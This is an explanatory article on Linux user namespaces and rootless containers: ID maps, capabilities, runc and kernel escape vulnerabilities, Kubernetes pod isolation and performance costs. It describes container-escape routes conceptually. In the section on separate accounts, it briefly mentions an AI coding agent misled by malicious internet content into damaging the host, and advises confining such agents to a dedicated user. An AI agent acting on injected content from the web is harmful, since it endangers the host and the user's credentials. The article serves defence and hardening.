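# Unprivileged user namespaces and rootless containers: what they protect and what they expose

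## What are user namespaces and rootless containers?

A user namespace is a feature of the Linux kernel that gives a group of processes its own user IDs and its own set of administrative powers, valid only inside the group. It lets a user with no special rights on a machine act as the administrator of a confined environment there. Rootless containers, which run under an ordinary user's account, depend on this. So do many browser sandboxes, the Flatpak system for desktop applications, and many of the sandboxes that AI coding agents run commands in.

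User namespaces reduce one security risk and increase another. A program that breaks out of a rootless container normally has only an ordinary user's rights on the host. But any user who can create a user namespace can also run parts of the kernel that only the administrator could once reach, and some of those parts have had serious bugs.

### The kernel, root and capabilities

The kernel is the core of the operating system. It controls the hardware and can read and write all of the machine's memory. To open a file, send a packet or start another program, a process must make a system call, which hands control to the kernel. The kernel checks whether the process has permission, then either does the work or returns an error.

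A container is a group of ordinary processes with a different view of the machine, including different files, different process numbers and usually a different network. It can include a whole Linux distribution except for the kernel (Priedhorsky, Randles and colleagues, 2021, *Minimizing Privilege for Building HPC Containers*). Unlike a virtual machine, a container has no kernel of its own, so every container on a host makes its system calls to the same kernel.

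In traditional Unix, processes with user ID 0, called root, skip the kernel's permission checks, and all other processes go through them. Since version 2.2, Linux has split root's authority into separate powers called capabilities, of which Linux man-pages' *capabilities(7)* lists 41. CAP_NET_ADMIN covers network interfaces, routing tables and the firewall. CAP_NET_RAW allows a process to send and receive raw packets, and CAP_SYS_TIME allows it to set the clock. The split is very uneven. CAP_SYS_ADMIN covers mounting filesystems, changing the hostname and dozens of unrelated operations, and *capabilities(7)* advises kernel developers to stop adding to it because it is already so broad that it could plausibly be called "the new root".

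Ordinary users sometimes need to perform a privileged operation, such as changing their own password. The older solution is a setuid-root program, which runs as root no matter who starts it.

### Namespaces, and why only root could create them

A namespace gives the processes in it their own instance of a resource that the whole machine would otherwise share. Linux has eight kinds. The list here follows CS50's *namespaces*, a university course's copy of the Linux manual page. Most of the dates come from *Understanding user namespaces* (Kerrisk, 2018), a talk by the manual pages' long-time maintainer.

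| Kind | What its members have to themselves | Arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Mount | The list of mounted filesystems, and so the file tree | 2002 |
| UTS | Hostname and domain name | 2006 |
| IPC | Message queues and similar channels between processes | 2006 |
| PID | Process numbers | 2008 |
| Network | Devices, ports, routes, firewall rules | about 2009 |
| User | User and group IDs, capabilities | 2013 |
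| Cgroup | The root of the tree of resource-control groups | 2016 |
| Time | Boot and monotonic clocks | Linux 5.6 |

Until 2013 only root could create namespaces, in large part because of setuid-root programs. If an ordinary user could start such a program inside a mount namespace they had set up, it would have real root authority over the machine while reading files the user had put in place of the system's configuration. According to the Linux man-pages' *user_namespaces(7)*, developers reserved many kernel features for root over the years because those features could confuse setuid-root programs.

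User namespaces remove the danger by ensuring that no process inside one can gain more power than the namespace's own root, which the rest of the machine treats as an ordinary user. The host's setuid-root programs can still run inside an ordinary user's namespace, but the kernel ignores their setuid bit because the files' owner, the host's root, isn't mapped to any user there.

In the April 2012 mailing-list thread *Completing the user namespace*, Eric Biederman, who wrote the feature, told other developers that root in a container could now do "no more harm than any other user can do" (Biederman, 2012). He said gaining privilege from a container would now require a kernel bug, but left readers to decide from their own threat assessments whether that was good enough for hostile code. He was more excited by the prospect of creating containers without privilege, and then of giving ordinary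 users mounts and networking.

Linux 3.8, released on 18 February 2013, opened mount, UTS, IPC, PID and network namespaces to unprivileged users (KernelNewbies, *Linux 3.8*, 2013). A few days later, Kerrisk's *Namespaces in operation, part 5* (2013) explained that user namespaces would let programs without root use functions previously reserved for root, with that power limited to the namespace. By 2018, Kerrisk was listing uses that included containers without root, browser sandboxes without setuid-root helpers, and Flatpak. But Red Hat Enterprise Linux, which most supercomputing centres rely on, did not fully support user namespaces until version 7.6 in October 2018, according to Priedhorsky and colleagues.

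### How user IDs map

The kernel identifies users only by number. Names such as "alice" are stored in files that other programs read, and the kernel keeps no record of which numbers have been assigned to users. A user namespace adds a table that maps IDs inside the namespace one-to-one to IDs outside it. The inside IDs are aliases, so when a process opens a file, the kernel compares the outside IDs.

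Take Alice, who has user ID 1000 on the host. The administrator has also set aside 65,536 further IDs for her, from 100000 to 165535, with a line in the file /etc/subuid. These are her subordinate IDs. Rootless Containers' *User Namespaces*, documentation from a project that builds tools for such containers, uses the same numbers. The map for her container has two lines of three numbers each, giving the first ID inside, the first ID outside and the length of the run:

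- 0, 1000, 1
- 1, 100000, 65536

So container user 0 is Alice herself, and for every *n* from 1 to 65,536, container user *n* is host user 99,999 + *n*.

| User ID in the container | User ID on the host |
|---|---|
| 0 (root) | 1000 (Alice) |
| 1 | 100000 |
| 2 | 100001 |
| 1000 | 100999 |
| 65536 | 165535 |
| 65537 and up | none |

If root in the container writes a file to a folder shared with the host, the file belongs to Alice. If a database running as container user 1000 writes a file there, the file belongs to host user 100999, an ID with no name and no login. Although Alice's host ID is also 1000, container user 1000 is not Alice and has no more access to her files than an unrelated host user would. Podman, a container tool with the same commands as Docker, has a separate mode for people who want the numbers to match. According to Red Hat, Alice keeps her own ID inside the container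 in that mode.

The host's root user, ID 0, is not in the right-hand column. Inside the namespace, its files appear to belong to user 65534, a placeholder for every ID without a mapping.

This assumes that nobody else on the host is using the subordinate range. If the administrator gives Alice a range that includes Bob's ID, root in Alice's container can switch to that ID and read everything Bob owns. Priedhorsky and colleagues warn about this mistake and note that IDs on network drives are easy to overlook when the drives aren't mounted.

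The kernel lets an ordinary process write only a one-line map, from its own ID to one ID inside the new namespace, so the process cannot write Alice's two-line map. A longer map requires CAP_SETUID in the parent namespace, where the process created the new one. Linux distributions therefore ship two small privileged programs, newuidmap and newgidmap, which check a request against /etc/subuid and /etc/subgid, respectively, before writing the map.

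Group IDs map in the same way, but the original design left a security hole. Unix checks a file's owner first, then its group, then everyone else, and stops at the first match. A file's permissions can therefore deny access to one group while allowing it to everyone else. A member of that group who could drop the membership would gain access. This did not matter before user namespaces, because only privileged processes could drop groups, but user namespaces let anyone do it. Linux 3.19 closed the hole by requiring a process without privilege in the parent namespace to permanently give up the system call for changing group memberships before writing a group map.

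### What root can do inside

The process that creates a user namespace starts with every capability in that namespace but has none in the namespace it came from, even if it was running as the real root. These capabilities apply only to resources that belong to the new namespace.

Each mount, network, PID or other namespace belongs to the user namespace of the process that created it. The kernel uses this ownership to decide whether a process may do something privileged. When a process tries to change the hostname, for example, the kernel checks whether it has the required capability in the user namespace that owns its UTS namespace.

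*User Namespaces and Capabilities* (Kerrisk, 2025), a set of course slides, demonstrates the rule with a shell that starts in a new user namespace and a new UTS namespace but stays in the machine's original network namespace. The shell can change the hostname because its user namespace owns the UTS namespace, but it cannot turn off a network device because the network namespace belongs to the initial user namespace, which exists from boot and in which the shell has no capabilities. If the shell had also created a network namespace, it could have configured that one freely, and doing so would have run kernel networking code once reserved for root.

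Chiang (2019), in *User namespaces*, also tried to read the host's file of password hashes and to listen on port 80 as namespace root, but both attempts failed. Root can normally read any file because it has CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE, but inside a user namespace that capability works only on files whose user and group are both mapped, and the password file belongs to the real root. Listening on port 80 failed because it was still a port of the host's own network.

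Some resources belong to no namespace. Setting the calendar clock, loading a kernel module and creating a device file all require the relevant capability in the initial user namespace, so namespace root can never do them. Namespace root can mount certain filesystems that the kernel generates itself, such as /proc and the in-memory tmpfs. Since Linux 5.11, it can also mount overlayfs, which stacks directories on top of one another and suits container images well. It cannot mount a filesystem from a disk or a disk image.

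A process that has a capability in one user namespace also has it in all the namespaces nested below, and the user who created a namespace has every capability in it from the outside. So Alice can always kill the processes in her container. By design, the container has no protection from her or from the host's root.

Kerrisk attaches a short qualification to the whole scheme: "Barring kernel bugs".

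### Being inside, creating and holding capabilities

Saying that a program "uses user namespaces" can mean that it runs inside one, that it is allowed to create one, or that it holds capabilities in one. Often only some of these are true of a program, and treating them as the same causes a lot of confusion about the security of user namespaces.

Every process is in exactly one user namespace, even if it is only the initial one. Priedhorsky and colleagues note that this is true even on machines where the administrator has disabled the creation of new ones. Running in a new namespace restricts a process, because it loses all capabilities outside that namespace and can no longer take on any unmapped ID.

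System policy determines who can create a user namespace. The standard kernel requires no capability to do so, but it limits how many each user can create. According to CS50, the administrator can change this limit, which also applies to root. A process cannot avoid the limit by nesting namespaces, because each new one also counts against the users who created the namespaces above it. Namespaces can be nested up to 32 levels deep. Setting the limit to zero prevents new user namespaces but does not affect existing ones.

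When a process in a user namespace starts a new program, the kernel recalculates its capabilities, and the process normally loses them all unless its user ID inside the namespace is 0. Kerrisk encountered this in 2013 with a shell that started before anyone had written the ID map, so the shell had no capabilities in its new user namespace.

The database from the earlier example runs as container user 1000 inside a user namespace and holds no capabilities there. If nothing forbids it, the database can create another user namespace nested inside the first, where it starts with the full set of capabilities. Keeping a program from regaining capabilities this way requires blocking namespace creation as well as removing its existing capabilities. A seccomp filter, which is a list of the system calls that a process may make, can block it.

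Conversely, a program can hold capabilities inside a user namespace but be unable to create another one. This may happen on a host where ordinary users are not allowed to create user namespaces, but a runtime with root privileges creates one and starts the program in it with several capabilities.

### How a rootless container starts

Matsumoto and Suda (2024), in *bypass4netns*, define rootless containers as the practice of running the entire container runtime, and not just the program inside, without root privileges. A rootful container whose program happens to run under a non-root ID does not qualify, because the runtime around it is still root. With Podman, a start goes roughly like this:

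1. Alice runs Podman under her own ID. Docker's usual design has a permanent background service running as root, and Podman has no such service.
2. Podman creates a user namespace. At this moment it has no ID map, so every user in it appears as 65534.
3. Podman calls newuidmap and newgidmap, and these write the map that Alice's entries in /etc/subuid and /etc/subgid permit.
4. As root of the new user namespace, Podman's process creates the mount, PID, network and other namespaces, which therefore belong to it, and assembles the container's file tree from the image.
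5. It starts the container's program, as container root or as whichever user the image names.

Only step 3 uses host privileges, and the helpers need few of them. *How does rootless Podman work?* shows that newuidmap on Fedora has only the CAP_SETUID capability instead of being setuid root. The helpers are still a security boundary, because one that wrote a bad map could give a user access to someone else's files. newgidmap has had a vulnerability of this sort, in which it failed to disable the system call for changing group memberships.

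Networking is awkward for rootless containers. A rootful runtime connects a container to the host through a pair of virtual network devices, one in the container and one on the host, and creating the host's device requires root on the host. Rootless containers instead rely on ordinary programs to copy data between the container and the host's own connections, which is slow. Matsumoto and Suda got more than 30 times the throughput by replacing the container's connections with ones opened directly on the host, again without root.

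### Three levels of container privilege

Priedhorsky and colleagues, who run supercomputers where almost nobody is allowed root access, classify containers by whether they use a user namespace and whether setting up that namespace required privilege.

| | User namespace | ID map | Root in the container is, on the host | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type I | No | None | Root | Docker, in its usual rootful form |
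| Type II | Yes | Many IDs, needs privilege | Usually an unprivileged user | Rootless Podman |
| Type III | Yes | One user and one group, needs no privilege | The user who started it | Charliecloud, and single-user mappings generally |

Docker had to be Type I at first because its first public release came in March 2013, a month after Linux 3.8, and had to support much older kernels. By design, anyone allowed to use the docker command on a Type I Docker host effectively has root access. Docker gained a Type II mode in 2019, though not as the default.

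Rootless Podman is in the row that needs privilege, but it needs that privilege only for the ID map. It still creates the user namespace as an ordinary user, so a distribution that stops ordinary users from creating namespaces stops rootless Podman as well as Type III tools. Type II is also broader than rootless containers, because a runtime that runs as root and puts its containers into a user namespace fits the definition too. The taxonomy describes what root in the container amounts to, so whose account the runtime uses has to be checked separately.

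Type III containers need no helpers or subordinate IDs, and they are often enough for running a finished program. Building images is harder because package managers are designed to run as root on a system with other users. In a plain Type III container, installing the OpenSSH client on CentOS 7 failed because the installer tried to give a file to another user. On Debian 10, the package manager failed when it tried to drop its privileges by switching to a user who had no mapping. Charliecloud, a container tool for supercomputers on which two of the paper's authors work, gets around this with a wrapper called fakeroot, which intercepts such calls and reports success without carrying them out.

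The single mapping also removes some isolation. In Alice's Type II container, the database runs as host user 100999, so the host's file permissions block its access to her private files even if they are visible in the container. In a Type III container, the database, the web server and everything else run under Alice's own ID. File permissions then don't separate them from each other or from her home directory, so protection depends on which files the mount namespace makes visible.

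## How much does a rootless container limit the damage of an escape?

A container escape occurs when a program in a container gains access to the host. How much a rootless container helps depends on how the program got out. iximiuz Labs' *Are user namespaces good for your health?* distinguishes three routes: a configuration mistake, a bug in the container runtime, and a bug in the kernel. An attacker who escapes through a configuration mistake or a runtime bug often has root on the host if the container was rootful, but normally has only an ordinary user's rights if it was rootless. An attacker who escapes through a kernel bug usually has root in either case.

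An ordinary user's rights can still be valuable to an attacker. On a developer's laptop, they include access to the developer's source code and SSH keys.

### Misconfigured containers

In a rootful container without a user namespace, container root is the host's real root. It is restricted only by the runtime, which drops most capabilities, hides sensitive files, and applies a seccomp filter and usually an AppArmor profile. "Privileged" containers have almost none of these restrictions, but people do run them. *Kubernetes UserNamespaces* (zwindler, 2026) says this was the usual way to build images inside a container before user namespaces were available. A user namespace reduces the damage a privileged container can do, because the container's capabilities don't work outside the namespace.

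Sharing host folders is the other common mistake. If someone shares the host's /etc with a rootful container, container root can rewrite the password file. Sharing /etc with Alice's rootless container exposes only what Alice could already read or change. But if she shares her home directory, an attacker with container root can read and change all her files in it without escaping.

Sharing the host's network is also risky. Matsumoto and Suda warn that it lets a container reach a type of local socket that host programs use to communicate. These sockets have no file permissions, so the ID map does not protect them.

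### Bugs in the runtime

While a runtime still has its own privileges on the host, it handles files that the container controls. If it mishandles one of those files, the container may be able to use those privileges. Docker, containerd, CRI-O and Kubernetes commonly rely on runc, a small program that sets up the namespaces and starts the container's first process.

In February 2019 Aleksa Sarai, one of runc's maintainers, announced a flaw in all versions of runc. Sarai (2019) explained in *CVE-2019-5736* that a malicious container could overwrite the host's copy of runc and so run code as root on the host. The attack required someone to run a command as container root, either in a new container started from an image the attacker controlled or in an existing container the attacker had already been able to modify. The default AppArmor policy did not stop the attack, but Sarai said that user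 namespaces did when used correctly, so that the host's root user is not mapped to any ID inside the container.

Ordinary file ownership provides this protection. Kinvolk's *Improving Kubernetes and container security with user namespaces* (2020) describes how a starting container can hold a reference to the runc file. The host's root owns that file, and root in a container with a user namespace is a different user on the host, so the kernel refuses the write. Alice's rootless container is safe for the same reason if runc is installed system-wide. If she kept her own copy of runc in her home directory, the attacker could overwrite it, but would gain access to her account, not root.

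On 5 November 2025, runc's maintainers released fixes for three more flaws, each of which could allow a full escape. Sarai (2025) said in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* that the attacks need a container with custom mounts, so people who never run untrusted images are not exposed. Dockerfiles, which contain the instructions for building images, can also specify such mounts.

All three attacks involve writing to files in /proc, where the kernel exposes many of its settings. One of these files names the program that the kernel starts when a process crashes, and the kernel runs that program as real root, outside every container. Writing to another can crash the machine.

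CVE-2025-31133 and CVE-2025-52565 let a process in the container write to dangerous files that runc normally hides or write-protects, if an attacker tricks runc into making them writable. The files still belong to the host's root, so a user namespace blocks the write, as it did in 2019. Running the container's program as a non-root user also blocks it, as long as the program cannot become container root.

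In CVE-2025-52881, runc itself writes to several files in /proc while setting up a container, and an attacker could redirect those writes to different files there. If runc is running as root, it is generally allowed to write to them. In a rootless container, runc runs as Alice, who is not. For that reason, OSV's *GHSA-cgrx-mc8f-2prm* (2025), a copy of the maintainers' full advisory, describes the privilege escalation as "entirely mitigated" in rootless containers. Sarai also lists rootless containers as a mitigation for this flaw, but does not list user namespaces on their own.

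| | CVE-2025-31133 | CVE-2025-52565 | CVE-2025-52881 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected versions of runc | All known | 1.0.0-rc3 and later | All known |
| What makes the harmful write | A process in the container | A process in the container | runc |
| User namespace without host root | Blocks the most serious attacks | Blocks the most serious attacks | Not listed as a mitigation |
| Non-root user in the container | Blocks the writes | Blocks the writes | Not listed as a mitigation |
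| Rootless mode | Adds protection | Adds protection | Blocks the escalation |
| Default AppArmor profile | Blocks most of the writes | No help | No help |
| Default SELinux policy | Little or no help | Blocks the writes | Probably little help |

AppArmor and SELinux provide less protection than their rows in the table indicate, because CVE-2025-52881 also lets an attacker start a container without them. An attacker could disable AppArmor this way and then escape through CVE-2025-31133.

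Even when a user namespace blocks the worst outcome, an attacker may keep a small advantage over an ordinary user if runc runs as root. Normally, if a user closes their home directory to others, other users can't reach a file inside it, even if the file itself is readable by everyone. According to OSV's *GHSA-qw9x-cqr3-wc7r* (2025), the attacker might still reach such a file because a privileged runc mounts it directly into the container.

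The runc maintainers now strongly recommend user namespaces for all containers and call them "one of the best security hardening mechanisms against container breakouts", according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-31133* (2025). They add that rootless mode can provide even more protection, because an attacker who exploits a bug in runc then gets only the privileges of the user who started it. LXC is an older container system whose developers consider containers without a user namespace insecure by design and don't treat escapes from them as security bugs.

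Rootless mode has had its own runtime bugs. CVE-2023-25809, a runc flaw that mostly affected rootless containers, could give a container write access to the host's resource-control settings for the user who started it. The container could not change other users' settings, and Ecosyste.ms lists the severity as low.

### Whose account the attacker gets

By default, rootless Podman maps root in the container to the user who started it, say Alice. A process that escapes as container root can therefore read her SSH keys, change her code and use any saved access tokens. It can also edit the files her shell runs when she logs in. If she administers the machine from the same account, those edits may give it root on the host the next time she does so.

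An attacker who escapes a rootless container doesn't immediately have root. This matters most on shared machines, where other users' private files stay closed to the attacker. The Kubernetes 1.37 announcement (2026) also points out that an attacker confined to an ordinary account cannot hide by altering the kernel, the boot loader or the firmware. An administrator can therefore trust the machine enough to investigate it, even if the user who ran the container has lost everything in their account.

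The database from the previous section can do less damage if it escapes, because host user 100999 owns nothing on the host except the container's own files, but only if the database can't become container root first. Images often include setuid-root programs, which still work inside the container, so runc's maintainers advise turning them off with the noNewPrivileges option.

Podman can also keep Alice's ID out of the container. In its "nomap" mode, container root becomes the first of her subordinate IDs, 100000 in the example, so it has no special access to her files. The "auto" mode does this too and gives each container its own range of IDs, so that containers cannot touch each other's files either. When Red Hat tested both modes with a folder from the home directory, the file in it appeared to belong to "nobody", and the container could not modify it.

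That is good for security but awkward for anyone who wants the container to work on their files. Podman can change the files' owner to match the container, but then Alice no longer owns them on the host. The auto mode can also run out of IDs. It failed on the author's first attempt because earlier containers had used up the whole subordinate range.

Some fixes for permission problems make the program in the container run under Alice's ID. Images for Postgres and the Jupyter notebook server run as a particular non-root user, who can't write to a folder that belongs to Alice. Ubuntu's copy of the Podman troubleshooting guide recommends the "keep-id" mode for them, and Debian's *userns.container.md*, a source file for Podman's manual, shows that this mode can map Alice to whichever container user the image needs. The server can then write to the folder because it runs as Alice, but if it escapes,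 it has the same access to the host as her account.

A separate account avoids much of this. The Kubernetes 1.37 announcement suggests creating a dedicated local user to run an AI coding agent together with a test cluster, so that an agent misled by malicious material from the internet can't break the host. An escape then reaches the files of an account meant only for the agent. The agent still needs some credentials to do its work, and those remain exposed.

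### Kubernetes gives each pod its own IDs

Kubernetes runs containers across many machines, grouping them into pods that each run on a single machine. User namespaces for pods became generally available in version 1.36 in April 2026. In its release announcement, Kubernetes (2026) said "rootless" isolation had finally reached its workloads. But a pod gets a user namespace only if its author sets hostUsers to false, and the container runtime still runs as root.

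On each node, the kubelet agent assigns every such pod 65,536 host IDs that no other pod there uses. These ranges start above 65,535 because most distributions use lower IDs for their own users and files. Programs running as container user 1000 in two different pods therefore have different IDs on the host. Without user namespaces, both would run as host user 1000, and after an escape each could read the other's files. No person's account is in any pod's range, so an escaped process runs under an ID that owns nothing of value, unlike in rootless Podman's default mode.

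Kubernetes' *User Namespaces* documentation says that several vulnerabilities rated high or critical were not exploitable with user namespaces active. One example is CVE-2021-25741, a kubelet bug that could let a pod reach files outside its volumes, including on the host's filesystem. With user IDs separate from the host's, the pod can still reach the files but doesn't own them. In its post on version 1.33, Kubernetes (2025) also demonstrated that user namespaces mitigated escapes using CVE-2024-21626, in which runc leaked a reference to a host directory, and CVE-2022-0492, a flaw in control groups. Even Edera, which sells virtual-machine isolation for containers, accepts in *Kubernetes Finally Has User Namespace Support. The Shared Kernel Problem Remains* that the claim about past vulnerabilities is accurate.

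User namespaces do much less to stop an attacker from misusing what the cluster deliberately gives a pod. As zwindler points out, root in a pod can still read the token that Kubernetes puts there by default for access to the cluster's control interface. If the administrator has given that token broad rights, an attacker can use it to move through the cluster without escaping to the node.

Volumes are another gap. When a pod with a user namespace mounts a volume, the kernel translates the file owners so that the pod sees the same ownership as it would without the namespace. According to the documentation, this applies to every volume, including hostPath volumes, which are folders on the node. So a pod that runs as root and mounts the node's /etc as a writable volume can change root's files there with or without a user namespace. Rootless Podman is safer against this mistake because Alice has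 no right to change those files.

Pod user namespaces also leave the kubelet and the runtime running as root. The design proposal, Kubernetes' *KEP-127* (2021), explicitly excludes running them without privilege. The 1.37 announcement lists serious bugs in both: a 2024 bug that could make the kubelet run commands as root, and a 2026 containerd flaw that let a crafted image run commands on the host. Kubernetes' *KEP-2033* gives older examples, including a kubelet bug that could delete files on the host.

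A separate feature, which reached beta in version 1.37 in September 2026, does run all of these programs as an ordinary user. Upgrading an existing cluster doesn't turn it on, so administrators have to set it up themselves. They can combine it with pod user namespaces. The table shows what an attacker gets in each arrangement, ignoring kernel bugs.

| Arrangement | A process escapes as container root | The runtime itself is tricked into acting |
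|---|---|---|
| Rootful, no user namespace | Root | Root |
| Kubernetes pod with a user namespace, runtime as root | An ID that owns nothing of value | Often root |
| Rootless Podman, default mode | Alice's account | Alice's account |
| Rootless Podman, nomap mode | An ID that owns nothing of value | Alice's account |

zwindler would put user namespaces last on a list of security measures for most clusters, after non-root images, policies that reject root pods, and small virtual machines for untrusted code. For a team that writes its own images, starting with non-root ones makes sense, since that also limits what an attacker can do without escaping. But a program running as user 1000 in an ordinary pod is still user 1000 on the node, and many third-party images expect root. A user namespace costs those teams one line of configuration if their storage supports it.

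### Why a kernel bug usually defeats the mapping

The ID map and the capabilities are data in the kernel's memory. They restrict a process only because kernel code checks them before it acts. Many serious kernel bugs let an attacker change that memory or run their own code in the kernel, and so escape those restrictions. Edera's *User Namespaces Are Not a Security Boundary* stresses that this also lets the attacker reach every other container's memory.

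An attacker with that access can change the kernel's record of who owns their process to the host's real root, without passing a permission check. This works whether the process started as Alice or as host user 100999. iximiuz Labs reaches the same conclusion and names GhostLock and four other recent kernel flaws that could lead to an escape.

The version 1.37 announcement says user namespaces are "not effective for mitigating vulnerabilities in the kernel itself" and recommends combining them with seccomp filters. Some other descriptions of the feature get this wrong. zwindler says that an attacker who escapes through a kernel exploit arrives on the node as "nobody". The 1.36 announcement lists kernel vulnerabilities among the ways container root can become host root, then presents user namespaces as the answer.

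A rootless container can still limit the damage from some kernel bugs, because not every bug gives an attacker control of the kernel's memory. CVE-2022-0492, which Kubernetes used in its demonstration, was a missing privilege check in the kernel's code for control groups. The attacker still had to write to a file owned by the host's root, which a process with a different user ID on the host couldn't do. KEP-127 describes hardening against only "some" future kernel vulnerabilities, which are probably flaws like this one.

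### What rootless operation costs

Networking has the best measurements. Matsumoto and Suda measured how fast containers on two virtual machines could send data over a single connection. The rootless containers used either the relay program slirp4netns or the researchers' own tool, bypass4netns, which avoids the relay.

| Container network | Through ordinary published ports | Between containers on different hosts |
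|---|---|---|
| Rootful | 17.9 Gbps | 3.4 Gbps |
| Rootless with slirp4netns | 0.57 Gbps | 0.66 Gbps |
| Rootless with bypass4netns | 19.7 Gbps | 19.5 Gbps |

Even the rootful containers were slow in the right-hand column because they, like the slirp4netns containers, used VXLAN, which wraps each packet inside another. The bypass4netns containers avoided that step.

The effect on real applications was smaller. Redis, an in-memory database that answers many tiny requests, ran almost twice as fast with bypass4netns as with slirp4netns. MySQL improved only slightly, because it spends much more of its time processing queries. A developer who runs tests or installs packages in a rootless container may hardly notice the difference, but it would matter on a busy file server. These figures don't apply to current Podman installations, which by default use a newer relay program called pasta.

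bypass4netns has its own drawbacks. Firewall rules set inside the rootless network no longer apply to the connections it replaces. In one test, a program making several web requests at once could not reach the server, because the kernel mechanism behind the tool silently missed some system calls.

In early versions of Kubernetes pod user namespaces, the kubelet had to change the owner of every file in a volume before a pod could use it. According to the Kubernetes 1.36 announcement, which gives no timings, this ruined start-up times for large volumes. ID-mapped mounts, added in Linux 5.12, translate owners when the volume is mounted, without changing the files, so the time this takes no longer grows with the number of files.

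The filesystem has to support such mounts. Most common ones do, including ext4, XFS and btrfs. The widely used network filesystem NFS does not, so a pod with a user namespace can't use NFS volumes. In practice nodes also need Linux 6.3 or later, because Kubernetes keeps secrets and access tokens in tmpfs, which gained support in that version. zwindler says that user namespaces break existing storage "in most cases". That seems too strong for an up-to-date cluster, because two of the post's three examples, Amazon's EBS and Ceph's block volumes, usually contain ext4 or XFS.

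A pod with a user namespace can't share the node's network, process list or IPC resources, can't use raw disks, and can't load kernel modules. This rules out some monitoring agents and network plugins. Running the node's own programs without root adds limits, because some network and storage drivers need real root. Since version 1.37, Kubernetes reports which nodes run this way, so administrators can send pods that need real root to other nodes.

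## Why does a user namespace let an ordinary user reach risky kernel code?

A user namespace gives an ordinary user capabilities that work only on the namespace's own resources. But using them runs kernel code, and every process on the machine shares that code and the memory it works in, so a bug there can have effects far outside the namespace.

### Two kinds of capability check

Before the kernel does something privileged for a process, it checks whether the process has the right capability. Kernel developers can write this check with ns_capable(), which checks for the capability in a particular user namespace, or with capable(), which checks for it over the whole machine. As the Linux kernel's *linux/kernel/capability.c* shows, capable() only calls ns_capable() for the initial user namespace.

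Alice has no capabilities in the initial user namespace, so she fails every capable() check however many namespaces she creates. She passes an ns_capable() check if it concerns a namespace she created. Whether she can reach a piece of privileged kernel code therefore depends on which of these two checks its developers used.

In 2012 much of the kernel's networking code still used capable(), so root in a new user namespace could do little with a network of its own. Eric Biederman wrote 17 patches to change this, and David Miller, who maintained the networking code, merged them that November. *Make the network stack usable by userns root* (Miller, 2012) quotes Biederman's explanation. The aim was to let unprivileged users use the network stack, "not that they will be able to talk to anyone", since a new network namespace has no connection to the outside. Biederman relaxed the checks where that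 appeared safe.

One of these patches, by Biederman (2012), changes nine lines, replacing capable() with ns_capable() in each. One of those lines is the check on messages to netfilter, the kernel's packet filtering framework. Instructions to nf_tables, which was added to the kernel in 2014, pass through the same check, so namespace root could reach it from the start.

Other operations still require real root. Biederman later added separate checking functions for netlink, the message channel used for most network configuration. One is for operations that are safe within a network namespace, and another is for those "only known to be safe for the global root".

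"Safe" here seems to mean that the operation, if it works correctly, affects nothing outside the namespace. If Alice adds a firewall rule in her own network namespace, the rule filters only the packets there. But to store the rule, the kernel has to interpret her request, allocate memory and link the new rule to existing ones, using the same code that does this for the host's firewall. If that code writes past the end of a buffer, it damages the kernel's memory, and an attacker who can control the damage may become root on the host.

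When only root could trigger such bugs, they mattered less, because root already controlled the machine.

### Which code each capability opens

A new user namespace comes with every capability, but three matter most here.

| Capability in the namespace | Kernel code it opens | Example of a flaw there |
|---|---|---|
| CAP_SYS_ADMIN | Creating other namespaces, mounting some filesystems | CVE-2022-0185 |
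| CAP_NET_ADMIN | Packet filtering, IPsec encryption, traffic control, routes, bridges, virtual network devices | CVE-2026-23111 |
| CAP_NET_RAW | Packet sockets, which send and receive raw network packets | CVE-2025-38617 |

The other two capabilities don't work on the host's network namespace, so Alice can use them only after she creates a network namespace of her own, which requires CAP_SYS_ADMIN.

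CAP_NET_ADMIN gives access to the most varied kernel code. Another of Biederman's 2012 patches let namespace root create network interfaces, set addresses and routes, and configure bridges, which join networks together. Two days after posting the series, Biederman proposed the same for tun and tap devices, virtual network devices whose packets go to an ordinary program instead of a cable. Rootless containers use a tap device when slirp4netns relays their traffic. Developers separately gave namespace root access to traffic control, which queues packets and limits their rate.

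The number of filesystems that namespace root can mount has also grown, from two in Linux 3.8 to the eight that the Linux man-pages now list. Each addition made containers more useful but also let ordinary users reach more kernel code.

Some of the code may not be in memory yet. The kernel keeps many features in modules, which it can load while running. Alice cannot load a module herself, but the kernel often loads one automatically to handle a request. If nothing has used nf_tables since the machine started, a request from Alice's namespace can cause the kernel to load it. An administrator who looks only at the list of loaded modules will underestimate what users can reach.

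Alice can load only some modules this way, because most of the kernel code that loads modules automatically accepts only names from a particular family, such as network devices or cryptography. *Improve Module autoloading infrastructure*, a proposed set of kernel patches, would have let administrators require a capability for automatic loading or turn it off completely, but it left loading unrestricted by default.

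### Faulty checks and faulty code

Some flaws are mistakes in the namespace rules themselves, where the kernel checks for a capability in the user's own namespace but then gives the user access to something outside it.

CVE-2017-17448 is an example. Linux firewalls use small helpers to follow connections in protocols such as FTP. Cernekee (2017) explained in *Add missing permission checks* that all network namespaces on a machine shared one list of these helpers. But the kernel only checked whether the user had CAP_NET_ADMIN in their own network namespace. Cernekee's request for the list failed as an ordinary user but succeeded from a new user and network namespace. The fix added a capable() check.

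The hole in group permissions that Linux 3.19 closed was also a mistake of this kind. Linux 5.12 fixed another, involving CAP_SETFCAP, the power to attach capabilities to program files. According to the Linux man-pages, before the fix a process with user ID 0 but without that capability could regain it in a new user namespace and create a program file whose capabilities also worked outside that namespace.

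In other cases the check works as intended, but the code behind it has an ordinary programming error. Kerrisk pointed out in 2018 that unprivileged users could now test for weaknesses in code that previously only root could run. One such weakness, CVE-2025-38617, is a bug in packet sockets. According to *A Race Within A Race*, an account of the bug by the security company Calif, it had been in the kernel since 2005, eight years before ordinary users could create user namespaces. When two pieces of kernel code ran at the same time, they could cause the kernel to use memory it had already freed. An attacker needed only CAP_NET_RAW, which a user namespace can provide, to become root and escape from a container.

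Developers can fix a faulty namespace check by making it stricter, as Cernekee did. When the check is correct and the code behind it has an ordinary bug, a stricter check would take the feature away from containers that need it. Developers have to find and fix the bug itself, and there may be many more like it.

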